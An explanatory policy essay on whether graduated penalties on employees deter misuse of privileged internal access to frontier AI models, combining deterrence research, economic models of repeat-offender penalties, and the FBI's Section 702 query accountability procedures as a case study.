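# Graduated sanctions for employees who misuse privileged internal access to frontier models

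## Staff access to frontier models, its misuse, and the possible responses

Graduated sanctions are penalties on an individual that start mild and become harsher when misconduct is repeated or more serious, under rules that the employer or a regulator publishes in advance. They might range from a written warning to suspension or dismissal. They could apply at companies that build frontier models, the most capable AI systems of their time. Some employees there can use models that are unavailable outside the company, and a few can access the files that make up the model itself. The question is whether penalties on the employee deter misuse of this access better than controls and liability that fall on the company alone.

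Most of this access is ordinary and necessary, because employees have to run a model to test it. According to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026), companies usually use their most advanced models internally for weeks or months of testing and adjustment before releasing them, if they release them at all. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for roughly six months before releasing it to the public. Anthropic began using Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusual hacking ability, internally on 24 February 2026, six weeks before announcing it. Some models may never be released. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed a stronger model, "Model 2", which it had no current plans to release, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

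Misuse by staff is a concern because they can use more capable models than the public can. Acharya and Delaney argue in *Managing Risks from Internal AI Systems* that internal systems may be well ahead of public ones in cybersecurity and biotechnology, and that this makes them a target for theft, misuse and sabotage.

### Who can reach what

Privileged internal access means an employee's or contractor's ability to use unreleased models, models without the usual safeguards, or model weights. Far fewer people need each successive kind of access.

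Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, a 2026 article on export controls, proposes sorting AI company staff by how much background checking they warrant. Most employees would need only basic screening. People who query unreleased models, or who test models for help with weapons or hacking, would need closer checks. The heaviest scrutiny would go to "the few who could move raw model weights or disable a model's safeguards". The article doesn't say how many people are in each group, and outsiders mostly have to guess. Delaney and colleagues want companies to give regulators approximate counts of staff at each level of access, in confidence.

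An unreleased model is available only, or almost only, to its developer. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) distinguishes this from an internally deployed model, which staff use for work that shapes the company's own research or infrastructure, and which customers may also be able to buy. The distinction matters for employee misuse because an engineer who uses a released model at work, with the ordinary safeguards and limits, has little that a paying customer lacks, but would have privileged access if the same model's filters were off.

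Safeguards are the refusal training, filters and monitors that stop a model from helping with harmful requests. Developers keep "helpful-only" versions without them because testers can't learn whether a model is able to do a dangerous task if it refuses to try. Anthropic, for example, used a helpful-only variant of its Mythos 5.1 model to measure how well it could run a simulated influence campaign. Outside cybersecurity evaluators and some early-access partners also work with models whose safeguards Anthropic has reduced, according to the company's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

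Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who copies them can run the model elsewhere. RAND (2024), a policy research organisation, singled them out for protection because they are the end product of all the developer's spending on computing, data and research. GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million to train. RAND estimated at the time that running a copy of such a model would cost under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a piece of a word). Very few staff need direct access to the weights, since an ordinary user only sends requests to a server that holds them. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that it had been cutting the number of accounts, human and automated, with standing access to systems that contain weights or customer data.

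An intermediate level of access is permission to fine-tune a model, which means training it further on new material. Delaney and colleagues list this separately from permission to query the model. Someone who can fine-tune a model can change how it behaves without holding a copy of it.

### Three kinds of misuse

An unlogged query is a request to a model that leaves no record for a reviewer to check. Suppose an engineer uses a test system that keeps no records to get an unreleased model's help with starting a side business. The harm is slight and mostly reversible. The engineer uses some computing time and may give outsiders a hint of what the model can do. But without a record, nobody can tell this case from a worse one, and the company learns of the request only through a colleague, a confession or some side effect, if at all.

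The person who sends an unlogged query is often not at fault for the missing record. At Anthropic, a single setting switched off both the biological-weapons filters and the logging of flagged traffic for outside contractors, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. That was the company's mistake. An individual misuses unlogged access when they choose it to avoid review or use it for something their job does not call for.

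It is hard to tell from outside how common such gaps are. In *AI companies’ unmonitored internal AI use poses serious risks*, the former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler advised readers to assume that a company cannot see all internal use of its models unless it specifically says it can. Adler was mainly worried about the models misbehaving, and wanted companies to log everything even where they fully trust their staff. By August 2026, Anthropic had moved some way towards this by extending after-the-fact monitoring to most internal use of its frontier models as agents, which carry out tasks with tools. Its announcement does not mention ordinary chat.

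The second kind of misuse is bypassing safeguards for an unapproved purpose. For example, a researcher with permission to use a helpful-only model for safety tests might ask it to look for weaknesses in the website of a landlord they are in a dispute with. The company can quickly end the researcher's access, and the model never leaves its servers. But ending access won't restore the landlord's website if the researcher has already used the output to take it down. Whether the misuse can be reversed therefore depends on whether anyone notices before the researcher uses the output.

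Misuse is hard to detect even with complete logs, because people who test models for dangerous abilities routinely write alarming requests as part of their job. A filter for harmful content will flag both an honest tester and one acting out of revenge. They differ in purpose, which a reviewer can determine only by comparing the request with the person's assigned work.

Unauthorised access to weights is the most serious of the three. For example, an engineer about to leave for a competitor might take a copy of an unreleased model's weights. Delaney and colleagues point out that other misuse happens inside the company's systems, whereas a stolen copy takes the model out of the developer's control entirely. The new holder can run it without restrictions or monitoring, and the developer cannot recall it. RAND counted at least one case by 2024, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable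 models of its time leaked irreversibly. The reports it cites concern models from Meta and Mistral.

Copying weights is easier to detect than the other two kinds of misuse, because frontier weights run to terabytes, and moving that much data takes time and shows up in network traffic. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report lists limits on outgoing data among its defences for this reason. But Anthropic acknowledges in the same report that its protections do not extend to "sophisticated insiders", meaning people who have lasting access to systems that process weights or can request temporary access to them. These people are best placed to take a copy, and once it is out, the company cannot see what happens to it.

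Some breaches at this level are not catastrophic. If an employee opens a restricted system without approval, looks around and copies nothing, the company can fix the problem by closing the account.

Not all misuse is deliberate. *We Need to Talk About the Insider Risk from AI*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, defines an insider as a person who betrays trust by exploiting, or intending to exploit, the access that came with it. Apollo Research's *misaligned ai as a new insider risk* uses a wider definition that includes harm caused by carelessness or mistake. A scale of penalties needs the wider definition because it has to cover careless employees as well as those who break the rules on purpose. It therefore has to distinguish negligent conduct (carelessness), reckless conduct (disregard of a known risk) and intentional conduct (deliberate breach). Carelessness is a realistic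 concern, as Anthropic says it is building controls to stop its employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections than it intends.

### Penalties on people and measures on institutions

The claim that misuse is the institution's problem, and that punishing individuals is irrelevant, could mean two different things.

One possible response is institutional controls, which act on the system rather than the person. They include access limits, default settings, prior approval, logging and audit. If a second employee must approve every request to access the model weights, a dishonest engineer cannot reach them alone, whatever that engineer thinks of the rules. These controls also work on careless employees, who are not weighing the consequences.

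Another possible response is institutional liability, meaning fines, lawsuits or regulatory orders against the organisation for what its staff did. This gives managers a reason to act but does not directly affect the employee, who may not know the liability exists. Managers might buy better controls or discipline staff more firmly. They might also look less hard for misuse if the organisation is liable for every case they find.

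Delaney and colleagues sort insider risk into means, motive and opportunity. Controls reduce opportunity, while penalties on individuals reduce the motive to misuse access, provided that those individuals expect to be caught. Delaney and colleagues count strong "deterrence mechanisms" as evidence that motive is in check, but the evidence they ask companies to supply under that heading concerns background checks, recorded violations and the handling of employees who cause concern. They do not ask whether the company has a published scale of penalties, or whether staff know what is on it.

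In practice the three responses overlap. Suspending an account punishes its owner and also removes the opportunity for misuse. Logging is a control, but penalties depend on it because without logs an employer can seldom prove who did what. Just Security similarly recommends that AI companies log what staff ask and what the model answers, because the record discourages misuse, helps to detect it and provides evidence afterwards. A hospital might pay a fine after a privacy breach, buy audit software, catch a clerk with it and dismiss the clerk. If breaches then fall, it is not obvious which of the three responses caused the decline.

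No serious employer relies on penalties alone, and hardly any would promise never to dismiss anyone, so comparing purely individual measures with purely institutional ones would settle very little. It is more useful to ask what individual penalties add where controls and liability already exist, and whether a graduated scale adds more than the usual practice of deciding each case as it comes.

### Why snooping is the comparison

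AI companies in their present form are only a few years old and publish little about how they discipline staff. Other institutions have faced a similar problem, snooping, for decades. Snooping means looking up records that one can technically access but has no work reason to see, as when a police officer searches for an ex-partner's address or a nurse opens a neighbour's chart.

The officer is first of all like a researcher who legitimately holds a helpful-only model in that both are authorised users. The officer has a valid password and has been trained to use the system. Defences built to keep strangers out therefore do not help against either of them.

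People who snoop also tend to have private motives, such as curiosity, jealousy, money or a favour for a friend, and these motives matter for a study of deterrence. Delaney and colleagues warn that foreign agents are a formidable risk and difficult to catch, and a written warning seems unlikely to deter a trained spy. It is more likely to deter someone who has a personal grudge but needs the salary. Trade-secret theft is in some ways a closer match for the copying of weights, but a thief who has already left with the files offers little chance to observe how a mild first penalty affects later behaviour. Snooping is often minor and repeatable, as an offence must be for a rising scale of penalties to apply.

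Large record systems commonly log who opened what and when, but these logs help catch misuse only if someone reviews them. The reviewer has to pick out the odd search among thousands of legitimate ones and ask the person who ran it what it was for. AI companies that log their staff's queries face the same task.

The comparison is looser in other respects. A snooper reads an existing record, usually about one identifiable person, while a model produces something new on request, which may harm strangers. Investigators can see from a search log whose file an officer opened, but they have to interpret the contents of a model query log. Stealing weights has no real counterpart in snooping, because a single theft can do all the damage, leaving no second offence to punish more heavily. AI companies also compete worldwide for researchers, so a researcher who loses a job over misuse may find another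 more easily than a police officer would.

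## How penalties and controls deter, in theory

The usual model of deterrence goes back to the economist Gary Becker. Becker (1968), in *Crime and punishment*, treated law enforcement as a matter of choosing how likely a penalty should be and how large. On this view a would-be offender compares what they stand to gain with what they stand to lose. Call the gain g, the cost of the penalty to the offender f, and the probability that the offence ends in that penalty p. For someone who simply compares averages, the threat deters when

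p × f > g.

Suppose an AI company dismisses staff for misusing an unreleased model. Dismissal would cost one engineer $500,000 in lost pay and shares, but only 2% of misuse ends that way, so the expected cost is $10,000. Another company suspends people instead, which would cost the engineer only $30,000, but it does so in half of all cases, so the expected cost is $15,000. If the misuse is worth $12,000 to the engineer, the threat of suspension would deter it but the threat of dismissal wouldn't. The figures are invented, and a gain such as satisfied curiosity has no obvious price, but the comparison doesn't depend on the exact numbers.

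For a penalty to follow, someone has to notice the misuse, trace it to a person, conclude that it broke a rule, and impose the penalty. Both companies could have equally good logs and detect half of all misuse, but if managers at the harsher one are willing to dismiss only one detected offender in 25, the overall probability of dismissal there is 2%. Because the probabilities of each step multiply, the overall probability is zero if any of them is zero, so even the heaviest penalty can't deter an unlogged query that nobody could ever discover.

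Institutional controls act on other parts of the same inequality. Logging and audit raise p. Prior approval lowers g because the engineer also has to deceive a colleague. An access limit removes the choice.

In the model, doubling the penalty deters exactly as much as doubling the chance of detection, and threatening a harsher penalty costs less than employing auditors. An employer that took this literally would threaten very severe penalties and rarely check its logs. Research on actual offenders gives little support to that strategy.

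### Certainty, severity and speed

Criminologists describe a penalty by its certainty (how likely it is), its severity (how harsh it is), and its speed, or celerity (how soon it follows the offense). In *Deterrence*, a 2017 review of the research, Nagin concluded that certainty, specifically the certainty of being caught, deters better than severity.

Nagin singled out five studies of the threat of prison as convincing. One looked at California's "three strikes" law, under which a third serious conviction brought 25 years or more. It compared people with two strikes to similar people who had been tried for a second strike but convicted of a lesser offense. Those with two strikes had arrest rates about 20% lower, a real but modest effect for such a severe penalty. Longer sentences for gun crime in Richmond, Virginia, had no apparent effect. Two other studies found no convincing drop in offending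 when young people became old enough for adult court, even though the young men surveyed in one of them knew that their risk of jail had risen.

The exception was an experiment on unpaid court fines, in which the imminent threat of even a short spell in jail made people pay. The experimenters called this effect "the miracle of the cells". Nagin attributes it to diminishing returns, meaning that adding a little to a short sentence deters, while adding years to a long one has almost no effect. If the same holds for salaried staff, which is an extrapolation from prisoners, an employer gains more by responding to misuse it now ignores than by adding a lawsuit to a dismissal.

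The evidence on detection comes mostly from policing. In one randomised experiment, doubling police patrols at high-crime spots cut calls about crime by 6% to 13%. When German soldiers arrested the entire Danish police force in 1944, robberies rose sharply, but crimes such as fraud were less affected. Misuse of a computer system is more like fraud than robbery, so the evidence from policing may apply less well to employees, who see no patrols and may not know whether anyone reads the logs.

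Nagin suggests that detection matters so much on its own because it can bring informal consequences, such as the disapproval of friends and the loss of social standing. These can begin with the arrest and may be worse than the formal sentence. An engineer whose manager asks about a strange query might feel some of this before any disciplinary process starts. Still, Nagin insists that detection has to lead to something unpleasant. The evidence is also little help in deciding what an authority should do after it catches someone.

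Speed is the least settled of the three. Tyler (2025) ranks it after likelihood and ahead of severity. Nagin is less sure, because researchers have seldom measured it and its effect is ambiguous even in theory. People like to put off paying a fine, for example, but may prefer to get a suspension over with.

### Do employees respond in the same way?

Research on workplace information security is closer to the question. *A Meta-Analysis of Deterrence Theory in Information Security Policy Compliance Research* (Trang and Brendel, 2019) pooled 35 studies with 10,547 observations. The studies measured how strongly employees' compliance with security rules correlates with their beliefs about penalties, on a scale where 0 means no correlation and 1 means a perfect one.

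| Belief about formal penalties | Average correlation with compliance | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| They are likely | 0.33 | 0.28 to 0.39 |
| They are severe | 0.29 | 0.22 to 0.35 |
| They come quickly | 0.22 | 0.13 to 0.31 |

These are small to medium effects. A correlation of 0.33 accounts for about 11% of the variation in compliance. Certainty ranks first, as in criminology, but the intervals for certainty and severity overlap so much that there is little evidence of a difference between them. The estimate for speed comes from only four studies.

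The severity of punishment mattered more where the misconduct was at least partly malicious, with a correlation of 0.40 against 0.24 elsewhere. That makes sense, because people who forget to lock a workstation aren't weighing the punishment against the benefits. But only one study in the malicious group concerned plainly malicious behaviour, and the certainty of punishment showed no such pattern.

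The main weakness is that many of these studies relied on employees' statements about what they intended to do, or what they would do in the place of a character in a story. *A summary of prior studies on employee noncompliance behavior* lists 53 publications on deterrence at work from 2000 to 2022, and 49 of them rely entirely on self-reports. A conscientious employee may follow the rules and also assume that the company enforces them, without the belief causing the behaviour. Trang and Brendel found no significant difference between hypothetical scenarios and questions about people's own conduct, but this offers little reassurance because both methods rely on questionnaire answers.

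Nurses were less inclined to break the privacy rules for medical records if they thought they were likely to be caught and punished, but the severity of the punishment made no significant difference. Monitoring had less influence on employees who were good with computers, so it may be less effective at an AI company. The prospect of harsh penalties made people who already disapproved of misusing the internet at work less willing to comply. One survey linked computer monitoring to more internal computer abuse.

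Only two of the 53 studies used records of what employees did. In one, a prompt asking staff to confirm their choice curbed personal browsing better than blocking sites or setting quotas, which is some evidence for institutional controls. In the other, a company punished staff who had broken its internet policy, and the punishment affected both the offenders and their unpunished colleagues for the remaining three months of data. That study had no control group, so something else that changed at the same time may explain the effect.

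Siponen, Soliman and Vance (2021) called on the field to examine the basic assumptions of deterrence theory. One obvious example is the assumption that employees have some idea how likely they are to be caught. No comparison of escalating and flat penalties appears in any of the 53 summaries, so the case for graduated sanctions has to rest on theory and on evidence from elsewhere.

### Why start with a mild penalty?

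Courts, regulators and sports leagues punish repeat offenders more harshly, but economists have found this hard to justify. Miceli (2012) explains in *Escalating Interest in Escalating Penalties* that if the first penalty already outweighs the gain, no rational person offends even once, so a heavier second penalty adds no deterrence.

In *A Note on the Optimal Punishment for Repeat Offenders*, Emons (2001) found that penalties should fall with repetition. In the model, a person has two chances to offend and must pay both fines from a fixed amount of wealth. Only someone already fined for a first offense can be fined for a second, so the second fine is less likely to apply, and a dollar deters more as part of the first.

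Suppose a person has $100,000 and would gain $10,000 from each offence. Under Emons's formulas, two equal fines of $50,000 deter them if the state catches at least 20% of offences. Fines of $25,000 and then $75,000 require it to catch 40%. If the state takes the whole $100,000 the first time it catches them, it needs to catch only about 11%, even though any later offence would go unpunished.

An employer's situation is different because a written warning doesn't reduce what an employee can later lose through dismissal. This weakens the argument for penalties that fall with each offence, but it doesn't justify penalties that rise. An employer who wanted the most deterrence could still dismiss everyone at the first offence, and the reasons against doing so depend on factors the simple model leaves out.

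The most obvious reason to make the first penalty mild is that people make mistakes. Suppose that in any year an honest employee has a 5% chance of accidentally doing something that looks like misuse. Under a rule of instant dismissal, one honest employee in 20 would lose their job every year. If such accidents are independent, the chance of having one in each of two successive years is one in 400, so a second incident is much better evidence of guilt. A harsh first penalty also causes over-deterrence, which means that fear of punishment stops people from doing legitimate work. For example, a safety tester might write fewer alarming prompts.

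But accidental offences don't always justify a rising scale. Emons (2007), in *Escalating penalties for repeat offenders*, added them to a similar model and found that penalties should rise with repetition when the gain from the offence is large, and fall when it is small. This weakens the case for a rising scale for snooping, where the gain is often only satisfied curiosity.

An employer can also learn something about a person from a repeat offence. *A Model of Optimal Fines for Repeat Offenders* (Polinsky and Rubinfeld, 1991) assumes that people differ in how much they gain illicitly and that the authorities can't see this gain, so a second offence is a sign of strong temptation. Even then, harsher treatment of repeat offenders could be best in only one of the model's four cases. Milder treatment could be best in another, and the best penalty didn't change in the other two.

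The argument about reluctant managers seems stronger for workplaces. A manager whose only options are to dismiss a valued engineer or do nothing will often do nothing, but has little to lose by giving a warning. In the example of the two companies, this difference in willingness explains why the $30,000 penalty deters more than the $500,000 one. Finding out how large the difference is at real companies requires evidence beyond the theory.

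A first warning also shows the offender that somebody reads the logs. An employee who had thought the chance of detection was 1% now has reason to think it is much higher, and colleagues who hear about the warning may too. A hospital trial tested this idea by warning staff who had opened records without a reason.

The warning may also teach evasion, since it shows the employee which activity the company noticed. In *Repeat Offenders*, Mungan (2010) showed that rising penalties can be optimal when offenders learn to avoid detection. In *Escalating Penalties for Repeat Offenders*, Dana (2001) argued that repeat offenders are more likely to be detected, which would justify a lighter penalty the second time. An employer has some control over the chance of detection. It can review a warned employee's queries more closely for a year, and may then be able to threaten a lighter penalty.

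The best-known evidence for graduated sanctions comes from the political economist Elinor Ostrom, who studied communities that had managed shared forests, fisheries and irrigation systems for generations without ruining them. According to *Design principles derived from studies of long-enduring institutions for governing sustainable resources*, these communities tended to punish rule-breakers based on the seriousness and context of the offence. Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás (2010), in *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management*, analysed 91 later studies and found that Ostrom's design principles held up well.

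It is hard to say how much of the success was due to the penalties, because the same communities also had monitors who were partly accountable to the users, and let most of the people affected take part in changing the rules. Employees of an AI company can rarely help change its rules. A farmer who takes too much water one night also does limited damage, so the community can start with a light penalty.

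Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite applied similar thinking to companies in *Responsive Regulation* (1992). They pictured enforcement as a pyramid. A regulator starts at the base with persuasion, moves up to warnings and fines if a firm doesn't cooperate, and keeps a drastic measure, such as withdrawing the firm's licence, for the top. Even if the regulator rarely uses that measure, the threat of it gives firms a reason to settle matters lower down. By the same reasoning, employees would soon stop taking warnings seriously if their employer never dismissed anybody.

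### Offences that do all their harm at once

A mild first penalty makes sense only if the employer can withstand the first offence. In Miceli's model, an enforcer can't distinguish people whom a penalty can deter from those whom nothing will stop, and it bears a cost whenever it punishes someone. Starting low avoids the expense of punishing the undeterrable heavily at the outset, but it means that "some early crime is tolerated".

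How much early misconduct is worth tolerating depends on the harm. In one version of the model, where detection is certain and the enforcer wants eventually to stop everybody it can, a rising scale is cheaper than a heavy first penalty only when

(deterrable share of people) × (harm per offence) < (undeterrable share) × (cost of imposing a penalty heavy enough to stop the most tempted deterrable person)

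If 90% of staff are deterrable and imposing such a penalty costs the employer $50,000, the harm has to be below about $5,600. Glancing at a colleague's file might cause that little harm, but stealing a copy of model weights would clearly cause more.

Penalties that escalate with repetition therefore cannot protect against an offence that does all its harm the first time. But a published scale can also set penalties by the gravity of the offence, and could assign the most severe one to a first offence of this kind. Even an employer's most severe penalty may not be enough to deter it.

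### When the employer's penalties run out

Dismissal is usually the harshest penalty an employer can impose. Polinsky and Shavell (1993), in *Should Employees Be Subject to Fines and Imprisonment*, point out that dismissal hurts less when the employee has other jobs to go to, and that a lawsuit can recover only what the employee owns. If the possible harm is greater than the most an employee can lose in these ways, the employee won't be careful enough even if the company is liable for all the harm.

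In one example, an accident would cause $500,000 of harm. Its probability is 4% if the employee is careless and 1% if the employee takes care, which costs the employee $2,000 in effort. Care is worthwhile because it cuts the expected harm by $15,000, so the company threatens to withhold all of the employee's pay, about $32,000, after an accident. But care lowers the chance of losing that pay by only three percentage points. That reduction is worth about $970 to the employee, less than the $2,000 of effort, so the employee doesn't take care.

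Now suppose the state can also fine the employee $100,000. The same three percentage points are then worth about $4,000, so care becomes the better choice. The company pays slightly higher wages to people who now risk a fine, but its total cost per employee falls from $50,000 to $38,000 because there are fewer accidents. (Polinsky and Shavell would also subtract the employee's fine from the company's liability, so that the two together equal the harm.) The state can collect more than an employer can because the threat of jail gives people a strong reason to find the money.

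By the same analysis, public penalties on employees are unnecessary when the employer's own penalties can match the harm, because liability on the company alone then produces the right amount of care. In theory, then, fines and prison terms for individuals add little for petty misuse but a lot where one person can do far more damage than they could ever repay. The accident in this example is visible to everyone, whereas misuse of access may stay hidden, which weakens the threat of penalties for both the employee and the company.

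Holding a company liable for misconduct can also make its threats against employees more believable. Arlen and Kraakman (1997) note in *Controlling Corporate Misconduct* that investigating and punishing staff is costly once the misconduct has happened, so employees may doubt that the company will do it. A company that faces a fine has a reason to follow through, and it can often investigate misconduct better than the government can. Liability could therefore counter the reluctance that reduced the chance of dismissal to 2% in the example of the two companies. Arlen and Kornhauser add in *Deterring Corporate Crime* that holding companies liable discourages individuals by expressing society's condemnation.

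Liability can also discourage a company from looking for misuse, so its design matters. For the widest range of cases, Arlen and Kraakman prefer high penalties that are reduced when a company monitors, investigates and reports properly. A company that did all three would still owe the harm divided by the probability of detection, which is $4 million for a $1 million harm that is detected one time in four.

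Their argument concerns corporate misconduct, which limits how far it applies here. As they describe American law, a company is generally liable only if the employee meant to benefit it, although courts apply this condition loosely. An engineer who uses an unreleased model to pursue a private grudge does not benefit the employer. To hold the company liable in such a case, lawmakers would probably have to penalise its failure to prevent or detect the misuse, rather than the misuse itself.

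## The FBI's escalating consequences for improper searches

In June 2023 the FBI adopted escalating penalties for employees who improperly search its surveillance data. Government lawyers had already been counting improper searches for years, so error rates are available from before and after the penalties began. But the FBI changed several other things at around the same time, which makes the penalties' effect hard to isolate.

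The data comes from Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), which Congress passed in 2008. It let the government collect the calls, emails and other messages of foreigners abroad from American communications companies, without a separate court order for each target. Agencies could not target Americans, but they picked up Americans' messages to targets. The FBI receives only part of the data. In 2025 it had access to material from about 3% of targets, according to the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2026).

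A query is a search of data that the government already holds, using a name, phone number, email address or other term. If the term is likely to identify an American person or company, the search is a US-person query, and stricter rules apply. Between 1,500 and 2,500 FBI employees queried Section 702 data in the year beginning April 2024.

Every query must meet a three-part standard. Its purpose must be to find foreign intelligence, the person running it must have specific facts suggesting that it is reasonably likely to find some, and the search term must be narrow enough to avoid bringing up unnecessary material. An agent who finds an American's number in a terrorist's phone probably has such facts, but one who searches for the names on a list of political donors in case something turns up does not. A query for a misspelt email address also fails, because the agent has no facts about whoever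 it belongs to.

The standard therefore covers a lot of conduct that is not snooping. Most of the FBI's improper searches involved people doing their jobs badly or carelessly, so its experience is better evidence about negligence than about spying on an ex-partner.

### Improper searches by the thousand

In about 2016, lawyers in the Department of Justice's National Security Division, who audit the FBI's searches, noticed a rise in improper ones, according to *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation’s Querying Practices* (2025), by the Office of the Inspector General, the watchdog for the department and the FBI within it. The lawyers attributed many of the improper searches to some staff fundamentally misunderstanding the standard.

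A tool called a batch job made these misunderstandings much worse by letting a user run many queries at once with a single justification, so one bad decision could produce thousands of improper searches. From 2019 to 2021, the lawyers identified tens of thousands of improper queries from batch jobs. FBI staff ran batch searches for more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign and for people arrested during the protests of summer 2020.

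The design of the FBI's systems caused many other improper searches. The systems could search several databases at once, and they included the Section 702 data unless the user opted out, so some employees searched that data without meaning to, or even knowing that they had. The FBI had chosen this default so that staff would be less likely to miss signs of an attack. No penalty could have deterred these employees, since they didn't know they had a decision to make.

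In 2018 the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which reviews the programme each year, ruled that the FBI's practices violated the statute and the Fourth Amendment, the constitutional protection against unreasonable searches. The FBI responded in 2019 by requiring a written justification for each US-person query, but it let staff pick one from a drop-down list. In September 2021 the court still called the problems "substantial and persistent".

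More effective changes came in 2021. In June and August the FBI changed its two main search systems to leave out Section 702 data unless the user chose to include it. In June it also began requiring an attorney's approval for any batch of 100 or more queries. That autumn it replaced the drop-down list with a text box where staff had to explain the facts behind each US-person query in their own words. In 2022 it added annual training and required its Deputy Director to approve searches for politicians and journalists.

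US-person queries fell by 93%, from about 3.2 million in the first half of 2021 to 223,000 in the second. The surveillance court saw the new default as the only apparent explanation, but the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's staff point out two others. One user's batch searches for possible victims of a Russian cyber threat accounted for almost all of the queries in the first half, and the approval rule for large batches began in June. The 93% figure therefore overstates the default's effect. More importantly, though, the DOJ Office of the Inspector General concluded that the default eliminated most of the improper queries that staff had been running by accident.

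The evidence for prior approval is also fairly strong. In September 2023 the FBI extended the requirement for an attorney's approval to batches of any size. Justice Department lawyers review every batch job, and by the time of the Inspector General's review they had found only two queries that failed the standard in batches run after the change. Errors were rare at first partly because staff had almost stopped using the tool. They ran 51 batch jobs in the spring of 2022 and only one in the autumn of 2023. But use has since recovered, and errors remained rare in 2025, when the FBI ran 3,486 queries in batches, about five times as many as in 2024.

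### The penalty steps

None of these changes punished anyone, and by 2023 members of Congress were asking what consequences, if any, FBI employees had faced for breaking the rules. That June the FBI adopted its FISA Query Accountability Procedures, which set penalties based on how many times an employee has been negligent in the previous 24 months.

| Finding of negligence | Consequence |
|---|---|
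| First | The employee loses access to FISA data until they have repeated all mandatory training and had one-to-one retraining and counselling with an FBI attorney. |
| Second | The same, and the employee must also sit in on a Justice Department review of queries. An attorney must approve every query they run for at least two weeks and up to a year. |
| Third | The employee loses access while an Assistant Director reviews their whole record of queries and decides whether they are fit to have access at all. Anyone who keeps it goes on a performance improvement plan. |

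FBI attorneys investigate each case, the employee has a chance to explain, and an Assistant Director decides whether the conduct was negligent. The FBI can suspend the employee's access in the meantime, but it sometimes waives the suspension when the error looks innocent.

Reckless or intentional misuse skips these steps, even on a first offense. The FBI refers these cases to the Inspection Division, which investigates misconduct under the general disciplinary code, and the employee immediately loses access until the matter is resolved. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's staff give the example of an employee who searches for information about a romantic interest. An Assistant Director can also refer someone for possible recklessness after a third finding of negligence.

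The steps for negligence are mild and never include a fine. They also serve as institutional controls, because requiring approval for a negligent employee's queries makes further misuse harder whether or not the employee dislikes it.

In April 2024 Congress passed the Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act (RISAA), which renewed Section 702 for two years. The act also required "zero tolerance" for wilful misconduct, escalating consequences for unintentional errors, and consequences for supervisors. The FBI already met most of these requirements. In July 2024 it added possible penalties for people who approve improper queries.

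RISAA also turned several of the FBI's earlier controls into legal requirements, including the default setting and written justifications. It added a requirement that a supervisor or attorney approve every US-person query in advance, except where there was a threat to life or of serious injury. The Justice Department also had to audit every US-person query within 180 days. The FBI allowed only attorneys to give the approval. This partly weakened the second penalty step, because everyone now needed an attorney's approval for US-person queries. For a negligent employee, the step adds approval only for other searches.

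### More than 800 cases, six findings

Between 12 June 2023 and 18 November 2024, the FBI decided more than 800 matters under the procedures and found negligence in six. It suspended all six employees' access and made them retrain. Most of the others involved typing mistakes, similar slips, or honest confusion about the rules.

Five of the six had applied the standard thoughtlessly, for instance by running queries that the FBI's training gave as examples of what not to do. The sixth had labelled a query about a US person as being about a foreigner in order to see the results without writing a justification. The query itself met the standard, but the false label looks more like a deliberate breach than carelessness. If the FBI treated it as negligence because nothing else was wrong with the search, then whether an employee faces the mild steps or the Inspection Division depends a good deal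 on who judges the case.

The FBI has referred one employee to the Inspection Division under the procedures. That person had run several searches for members of media organisations without the required special approval, and the question was whether this was intentional.

FBI witnesses told the DOJ Office of the Inspector General that nobody had received a second finding of negligence. This is weak evidence that the first penalty works, since second findings would be rare anyway. If about 2,000 people were running queries, the six who received a finding were roughly one in 300. Even if those six were ten times as likely as their colleagues to receive another finding over a similar period, there would still be about an 80% chance that none of them did. Because nobody had reached the second or third step, the FBI's experience also can't show what happens when the penalties escalate.

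It also contains very little about people who misuse access for private reasons. In the same 17 months, the FBI reported no queries unrelated to its investigations. The threat of referral may have deterred such searches, or FBI staff may have seldom run them in this database. Cases at the NSA show that deliberate misuse does happen at intelligence agencies.

RISAA requires the FBI to send Congress further reports on the penalties each year. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's staff did not receive the 2025 report in time to use it, so their account of the penalties uses figures through November 2024.

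### How much did the penalties add?

Among the queries that Justice Department lawyers reviewed, the share failing the three-part standard fell from about 9.4% in 2021 to 3.1% in 2022, and to less than 1% in the year after RISAA. The penalties began in mid-2023, so roughly three quarters of the drop, in percentage points, came before they took effect.

Two audits by FBI staff support this. In a sample of searches from the year to March 2021, 18% failed the standard. In a second sample, from July 2021 to March 2022, 4% did. The auditors designed the second audit to test the new default, the approval of large batches and the new training. The samples included some data collected under other parts of FISA, so their failure rates differ from the Justice Department's, but both sets of rates fell at the same time.

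The penalties may still deserve some credit for the later fall in the error rate from 3.1% to under 1%. That is a drop of at least two thirds, as large in relative terms as the earlier one. But several other controls arrived in the same period. In September 2023 the FBI began requiring the written justification before a query ran, because some staff had found ways to read the results without entering one. That month it also extended the approval requirement to all batch queries, and in April 2024 RISAA extended it to all US-person queries.

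The DOJ Office of the Inspector General thinks the penalties have "likely improved" compliance but says it cannot measure by how much. It did not try to measure the separate effect of any other reform either. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's staff agree. Their shared assessment seems reasonable, but it relies on the judgement of people close to the programme, and nobody compared offices that had the penalties with offices that didn't.

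Searches for foreigners provide another rough comparison. In most cases staff can run these without a written justification or an attorney's approval, but they are still answerable for negligence. The Justice Department's lawyers reviewed 10,667 such queries at 18 field offices and one headquarters division after RISAA, and 1.4% broke the rules. The rate for US-person queries, which have the extra controls, was also 1.4%. If prior approval accounted for nearly all compliance, one would expect more errors where it was missing.

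This is mildly encouraging for the penalties, but the default setting and the annual training also cover both groups. The two groups also had different mixes of errors. Nearly half of the improper searches in the foreign group were mislabeled US-person queries, and another 43 came from one user trying to clear out spam.

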